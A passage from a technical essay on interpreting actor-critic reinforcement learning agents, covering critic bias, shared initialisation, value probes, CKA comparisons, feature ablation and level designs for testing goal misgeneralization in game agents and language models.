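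Suppose the critic's output rises by 0.001 with every token only because the response looks more complete. Each δ in the advantage estimate is then 0.001 too high, and with λ = 0.95 these errors add up to 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02 for tokens far from the end. Tokens near the end accumulate less error, so training favours early tokens and the responses shrink. The rise would also mislead anyone reading the critic, since a low value early in a response would not mean that the policy was likely to fail.

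*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that critics that started from a reward model and from a supervised language model converged to similar results. A likely reason for the different finding in 2025 is that long solutions give the bias more tokens to build up over.

### Training the critic before the policy

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, VC-PPO, trains the critic before the policy starts to change. A fixed policy generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their actual rewards until its error is low. VC-PPO also uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy. With λ = 1, the final reward counts in full even for early tokens. The two changes together raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both.

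Newer systems use similar warm-ups. *TPPO* (2026) trains the critic for 200 steps while holding the policy fixed. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses the same 122-billion-parameter architecture for its critic and policy. Its warm-up trains both networks on one pass through a set of tasks, then keeps only the critic. The critic in such systems has therefore adapted to predicting value before the policy's main training begins.

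Training settings often let the critic change faster than the policy. *S3AC* (2026) gives its critic five times the policy's learning rate and two passes over each batch, while the policy gets one. A new value head has very small weights, so it passes only a small gradient down to the trunk, while its own gradient is far larger. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shrinks all gradients together when their combined size exceeds a limit, so a large head gradient makes the trunk's gradient even smaller. *S3AC* raises the critic's limit from 1 to 10 to reduce this effect.

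Some critics also receive information that the policy lacks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic reason in text before it gives a value. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and a running average of the policy's recent rewards. The written reasoning is easier to interpret than a single number, but it is another model's assessment of the policy. If the critic writes that a solution depends on a certain step, that doesn't show that the policy has a feature for that step.

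### Starting from the same weights

Two game networks that start from different random weights have no natural correspondence between their features. Even if both detect buzzsaws, they will probably do so in different channels. But if a language model's critic starts as a copy of its policy, the two initially differ only in their heads. At that point, the same text produces identical activations in every layer below the heads, so a probe of the critic's trunk is also a probe of the policy's.

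This correspondence can weaken as soon as either network trains. How much the two have in common at the start of reinforcement learning depends on the design:

| How the critic starts | Features in common with the policy at the start | What can make them differ |
|---|---|---|
| As a value head on the policy's transformer | all | nothing, though the two heads may use different features |
| As a copy of the policy | all, if the critic has no warm-up | the warm-up and later training |
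| As a reward model with the policy's base model | many, probably | training on rankings, the warm-up and later training |
| As a reward model of another size or family | no direct correspondence | different pretraining as well |

InstructGPT's largest policy belongs in the last row, because its critic was a much smaller model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that correspondence can survive training. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) compared two models trained from Qwen-2.5-7B in separate reinforcement learning runs. In each model, they identified the coordinates of the hidden state (a layer's activations at one token) that were most useful for predicting reward. The two sets overlapped more than expected by chance. However, both models were policies, and a critic's features may drift further because it has a different training loss and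 often a higher learning rate.

### Value signals in the policy itself

Researchers can also look for value information in the policy without a critic. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, trained a linear probe to predict a policy's average reward on a prompt from the policy's hidden states and the entropy of its token probabilities. Across four models and five datasets, they compared the probe with a separate critic that started from the same checkpoint as the policy. The probe's predictions correlated better with the measured rewards in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. For Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.870 for the probe and 0.676 for the critic.

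This is good evidence that the policy's activations contain value information, but the comparison favours the probe because it had access to one of the policy's responses, while the critic had only the prompt. In a closely related experiment with Qwen3-4B, a probe limited to the prompt's hidden states reached a correlation of 0.569, lower than the critic's 0.676. Entropy alone reached 0.780. Much of the signal may therefore be that the policy is less certain of its next token when a problem is hard.

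Choi and colleagues also trained policies using the probe in place of a critic. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 over 17 benchmarks when trained this way, compared with 57.2 when trained using PPO with a full-sized critic. The information that a linear probe can extract from the policy was therefore enough for training. This doesn't show that the policy used the same information to choose tokens, or that the critic's features resembled the policy's.

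Xu and colleagues tested use more directly by removing features. They trained a small probe to predict the eventual reward, ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by their weight in the probe, and found that fewer than 1% were enough for the prediction. They call these coordinates value neurons. They then set the top 1% to zero, in one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems:

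| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Most useful for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

The policy depends on these coordinates, but perhaps not because they encode value. Xu and colleagues point out that the value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt many computations. Removing value neurons from one layer left factual recall largely intact, which is evidence against such general damage. But a factual answer is short, so a damaged model might still produce one while failing at a long calculation.

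As motivation for expecting value information in a policy, Xu and colleagues cite a formula for an ideal agent that maximises reward plus entropy:

log π\*(a | s) = [ Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) ] / τ

Here τ sets how random the policy is, and the asterisks mark the optimal policy and its values. The formula links the policy to the advantage, so it is a better reason to expect advantage information than value information.

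*Represented but Not Used* measured how often value information fails to guide the policy. In a small navigation game, a probe of the model's activations identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model. The model preferred the best move while the probe missed it in at most 1.8% of states. In a simulated web shop, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of states, and only the model was right in 8.3% to 12.7%. The probe may have computed some of the values itself from other information, such as the map, so these figures don't prove that the models had evaluated the moves.

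Changing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. The researchers then learned a second direction from how activations naturally differ between better and worse options. Shifting activations along this second direction in later layers affected choices more reliably, and raised one model's average reward in the web shop from 0.358 to 0.452. So the direction that best predicts value may not be one that affects the policy, even when the same network computes both.

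### What carries over from game agents

No published study appears to have directly compared the features of a language model's policy and critic, as Garcin and colleagues did for game agents. Some conclusions still carry over to language models by argument. For example, a separate critic's advantage estimates don't show which features the critic used, whatever kind of network it is.

A critic can still need features that the policy doesn't. Suppose an easy and a hard problem both call for a solution that begins "Let x be". The policy can write the same opening for both, but the critic should predict a higher reward for the easy one. The critic might even learn to recognise individual prompts. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts for 256,000 responses, so each prompt came up about eight times. That gives a critic some opportunity to memorise, though probably less than training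 on 200 Procgen levels does. How much language-model critics memorise is an open question, and we can't infer it from the percentages for game agents, because the actors and critics in those agents had no shared pretraining.

One argument about shared trunks does not apply to language models. A Procgen agent's policy head has so few outputs that most directions in the trunk's features cannot affect them. OLMo-3-7B, one of the models that Choi and colleagues trained, has 4,096 features at each token, and a language model's policy head turns its features into tens of thousands of logits, so almost any change in the final features can affect some token's probability. However, a value head may still rely mainly on features that barely affect the tokens the policy is likely to choose.

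## How can one check whether a critic reading applies to the policy?

Researchers can check a critic reading against the policy by probing the policy's own trunk or comparing the two networks' features, but these methods only show what the policy's network contains. Removing a feature and measuring the effect on the action probabilities can show that the policy uses it. Levels built so that different goals call for different actions test which goal the policy pursues.

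### Probing the policy's trunk

A value probe predicts the agent's later reward from the frozen features of the policy's trunk. If the critic reading is about a particular object, such as the end wall in CoinRun, the probe should predict whether that object is in view.

A project on the forum LessWrong tried this with Pong. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, trained PPO agents to play against each other and mostly studied one with separate actor and critic networks. They trained some probes with the critic's outputs as labels and others without any labels. The unlabelled probes relied on one player's gain being the other's loss. If a position is worth f(s) to one player, the same position seen from the other side, s′, should be worth −f(s). The loss was

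L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α [ (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)² ]

The term with α stops the probe from outputting zero everywhere.

The unlabelled probes had some success in finding value in the late layers of the critic, but in the policy network they found which side the ball was on or approaching. The loss helps explain this, because a feature that equals +1 when the ball is on the player's side and −1 when it is on the other gives a loss of zero. Value gives a higher loss because the critic's estimates were close to zero for most positions until the ball had passed a player, and a value of zero for both players gives a loss of 2α.

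The labelled probes did detect value in the policy network. But Dumas and colleagues did not measure any probe's accuracy or examine their shared-trunk agents, so this evidence is only preliminary.

A labelled probe can also compute the answer itself. In Pong, the ball's position and direction are good predictors of who will win the point, so a probe could compute value from them even if the policy never does. Bush and colleagues controlled for this in Sokoban by training the same kind of probe on the raw observation. Their smallest activation probes read 32 activations at one square and had only 160 parameters, which left them little capacity to compute anything themselves, yet they did far better than the observation probes. Letting the probes read a three-by-three patch of squares greatly improved the observation probes but barely changed the activation probes, which suggests that the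 agent had already brought the relevant information together at each square.

For image-based games, a network with random weights is a useful second baseline, because even untrained layers turn an image into features that a linear probe can use. Suppose a probe on the trained policy's trunk explains 80% of the variation in returns, and a probe on an untrained copy explains 45%. Only the 35-point difference is evidence that training made value easier to read. The researcher should also test the probe on new levels, since it could otherwise memorise which levels usually go well. Even if the probe passes that test, the policy may represent only features from which value can be estimated, such as the planned squares that the Sokoban value probes of Taufeeque and colleagues were probably counting.

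Dumas and colleagues also shared a plan for finding value in the policy networks of single-player PPO agents, starting with simple grid games and working up to Breakout. The plan compares the trained policy with noisy versions of itself, because a single-player game has no opponent whose value should be the exact opposite. It fits a value probe for each version and requires the trained policy's values to be higher in every state. Constant outputs would satisfy this requirement, so another term rewards probes whose output varies.

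The plan also includes terms that use the rewards the agent received. A commenter objected that this was "cheating", because a probe trained on real outcomes may learn what happens in the game rather than what the agent expected. The objection matters most for an agent that misjudges its situation. As a final check, the plan uses the probe's values to choose moves in simple games and compares the resulting moves with the policy's. Similar play would be encouraging, but a policy can make the same moves without using any values.

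### Comparing the two networks' features

With separate networks, a researcher can compare all the features at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a widely used measure for this, centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher runs the same frames through both trunks and makes two tables, X for the policy and Y for the critic, with a row for each frame and a column for each feature. After subtracting each column's average,

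CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if pairs of frames that look similar to one network also look similar to the other. It ranges from 0, for no linear relationship, to 1, for features that match after a rotation and a change of overall scale. Ignoring rotations is essential here, because two separately trained networks may hold the same feature in different channels. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match up corresponding layers in networks that started from different random weights, while earlier measures failed.

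The trouble is that CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most, whether or not the networks use them. Suppose all the features are independent, with standard deviation aᵢ in the policy and cᵢ in the critic. The formula then becomes

CKA = Σ aᵢ²cᵢ² / √( Σ aᵢ⁴ · Σ cᵢ⁴ )

We can apply it to two invented pairs of networks, using features for a free path, the end wall and the background:

| Policy's features (standard deviation) | Critic's features (standard deviation) | CKA |
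|---|---|---|
| path (3), wall (1) | path (1), wall (3) | 0.22 |
| background (3), path (1) | background (3), wall (1) | 0.99 |

Two networks with identical features can score 0.22, and a policy with no wall feature can score 0.99 against a critic that has one.

Trained networks can have such imbalances. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify inputs by an easy feature and a hard one. It classified new inputs correctly by both features, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. By a measure closely related to CKA, the network looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard one. In a game, the background could dominate both trunks in the same way.

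Networks can also pack more features into a layer than it has channels, which is called superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that CKA then depends on both which features each network has and how it packs them. If two networks pack the same n features into m channels in independent random ways, their CKA score is roughly m / (m + n). With 2,000 features in 256 channels, that is about 0.11. In simulations, pairs that shared only some of their features could score higher than more heavily compressed pairs that shared all of them. Liu, Issa and colleagues recovered the underlying features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. Comparing the recovered features brought the score back close to 1 where there were enough channels.

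A single unusual frame can also distort the score. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving one data point in one of two identical sets of features can reduce their CKA almost to zero.

For these reasons, a CKA score can't confirm or refute a reading about one feature. It is better suited to tracking change, for example when a language model's critic starts as a copy of the policy. The score is then 1 at the start, and a fall during training would show that the two networks' features were becoming less similar, though not which features had changed.

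### Removing a feature

If the actor and critic share a trunk, a researcher can remove a direction from the trunk's activations, as in the CoinRun edits, and compare the action probabilities and value estimates on the same frames before and after. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which PPG uses as a penalty, is a convenient measure of the change in the action probabilities.

In the three-feature example, removing the end-wall feature cuts the value by 6 and lowers the probability of going right from 0.982 to 0.953. The divergence is

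0.982 ln(0.982 / 0.953) + 0.018 ln(0.018 / 0.047) ≈ 0.012 nats

Removing the free-path feature doesn't change the value, but the policy divergence is 0.241 nats. In this frame, the wall feature strongly affects the critic's value estimate but hardly affects the policy. Someone watching the original agent make repeated decisions in this frame would need to see about 80 of them to gain one nat of evidence that its wall feature was intact, but only about four for the free-path feature.

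One frame is not enough, though, because the effect varies between frames. When the path is blocked, removing the wall feature produces a divergence of 0.111 nats, about nine times that in the original frame. A small divergence can also matter in play. In the original frame, the removal raises the probability of going left from 0.018 to 0.047, so the agent makes that move 2.6 times as often. If the move is sometimes fatal, the agent will die more often. Researchers should therefore look at the frames with the largest divergences as well as the average, and test the edited agent in play.

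Interventions on the activations need a control, since any large enough change will affect the policy. *Represented but Not Used* tested directions meant to steer language-model agents by value. It compared them with random directions of the same size and counted how often the chosen action changed. If the intervention removes a feature, the equivalent control is to delete random directions that carry as much variance as the feature.

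Interventions can also push a network into states that never occur naturally, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with. Setting a feature to zero is reasonable in the invented example, where zero means no wall is in view. In a real trunk, zero may not correspond to any frame, so it is safer to replace the feature's activation with its value from a real frame without a wall.

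Adding a feature gives weaker evidence that the policy relies on it than removing the feature does. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) reports that, at the places tested, a direction in a language model could steer behaviour effectively but contributed little to the model's normal route from a cue to an action. Successful steering shows that the policy can respond to a direction, but the policy may rarely rely on it in ordinary play.

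### Finding the matching direction in a separate policy

In an agent with separate networks, a researcher cannot directly remove a critic direction from the policy. A direction in the critic's trunk is a list of 256 weights on the critic's features, and the same weights applied to the policy's features would pick out an arbitrary mixture. The researcher must first find the direction in the policy that carries the same information.

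If the critic's feature has a clear meaning, such as "the end wall is in view", the researcher can label frames for it, train a probe on the policy's trunk and remove the probe's direction. If the feature has no obvious meaning, the researcher can use its activation in the critic as the label and fit a linear model to predict it from the policy's features. If the model fails on new frames, this suggests that the policy's trunk lacks the feature, at least in linear form. If the model succeeds but the wall and the coin always appear together in the training frames, it may be relying on the policy's coin feature instead. The frames should include some in which only one of the two is in view.

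The direction that best predicts a feature may still not be the one that the policy head reads. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, finds directions by their effect on behaviour instead. The method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the relevant information into a few coordinates, then copies those coordinates from one network to the other. Applied to an actor and a critic, the edited policy features would be

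h′ = Q_P⁻¹ [ (1 − D) Q_P h_P + D Q_C h_C ]

h_P is the policy's features for one frame, and h_C is the critic's features for another. Q_P and Q_C are the learned rotations, which can include a change of scale, and D selects the coordinates to copy. Suppose h_P comes from a frame without the wall and h_C from a frame with it. Training adjusts the rotations until the edited policy gives the action probabilities it would give if its own frame contained the wall. Training also uses copies from the policy to the critic and within each network.

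Grant tested the method on networks that process sequences, including small ones that had to count items and produce the same number of responses. If the method were used on an actor and a critic, and the policy ignored the wall, the target probabilities would be the same with and without the wall, so a copy that changed nothing relevant would match them perfectly. The researcher must therefore first check that showing the wall changes the policy's output.

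An older method, model stitching, learns a one-way map from one network's features to another's and checks whether the receiving network still works. Grant points out that the map can draw on information that the source network contains but doesn't use. So a critic's trunk could supply everything the policy needs even if the critic's value output depended on quite different features.

### Levels that separate possible goals

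None of these tests can show what the policy is pursuing, because that requires putting the agent in situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines such situations in terms of a true goal and a proxy goal, which might be reaching the coin and reaching the end wall. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

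The word "some" matters when designing a test. If the coin lies on the way to the wall, one policy may jump over it and another may run into it, though both are heading for the wall. The level is distinguishing, but an agent that touches the coin there has not revealed its goal. It is better to choose levels in which the goals require different moves from the start:

| CoinRun level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end wall | If the agent just moves right |
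|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | right | right | right |
| Coin to the left of the start | left | right | right |
| No coin, agent just past a permeable wall | no prediction | left | right |

Moving the coin can't distinguish an agent that seeks the wall from one that just moves right, so Langosco and colleagues also needed the permeable wall.

The minimax-regret experiments used mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. In one environment, the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner during training, and the proxy goal was to reach that corner. In another, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key. Test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that valued keys for themselves would waste time collecting more than it needed.

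With standard training, agents in both environments followed the proxy until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, although 1% was enough to prevent this when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. Skipping the test is therefore not safe just because training included a few distinguishing levels.

The researchers also made 122 versions of a single maze, keeping the starting point fixed and moving only the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese only when it was within a limited range of positions, and better training widened that range. So an agent can behave as if it is pursuing the cheese in some places and not in others. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on one goal object or on two in succession. It similarly tries to predict their behaviour in new situations from a few hidden variables that change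 during training.

Recording the action probabilities can reveal a weak goal that doesn't show in the agent's route. Suppose the policy goes left with probability 0.30 when the coin is on the left and 0.05 when there is no coin. The agent will usually go right in both levels, but the coin clearly affects its choice.

An agent may also fail to reach the coin simply because it lacks the skill. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability instead of a missing goal, and gives its agent standard capability tests first. A CoinRun agent that has always moved right may be bad at jumping to the left. A researcher could test this with levels in which the only route to the usual coin by the end wall begins with a few jumps to the left. If the agent completes these levels but ignores a coin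 on the left, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

The levels can only distinguish between goals that someone has thought of. A critic reading can suggest more goals to test, even if it turns out to be wrong about the policy. If the critic responds strongly to the end wall, "reach the wall" becomes a candidate goal, and before running the agent, the researcher can write down how it would behave if it had that goal.

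### What each design allows

How much of this work remains after reading the critic depends on the design. For each design, the table lists what is still needed to show that the policy uses a feature. With any design, a claim about the policy's goal also requires levels that distinguish between possible goals.

| Design | Readout | Network it reads | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk (PPO, IMPALA) | value head | trunk shared with the policy | remove the feature and measure the action probabilities |
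| Separate networks | critic's value | critic only | find the feature in the policy's trunk, then remove it there |
| PPG, two networks | critic's value | critic only | same as for separate networks |
| PPG, two networks | auxiliary value head | policy network | remove the feature after an auxiliary phase and again after the next policy phase |
| DAAC | critic's value | critic only | same as for separate networks |
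| DAAC | advantage head | policy network | remove the feature and check the action probabilities as well as the predicted advantages |
| IDAAC | critic's value | critic only | same as for separate networks, without treating a failed value probe as evidence that the policy has no goal |
| IDAAC | advantage head | policy network | same as for DAAC's advantage head |
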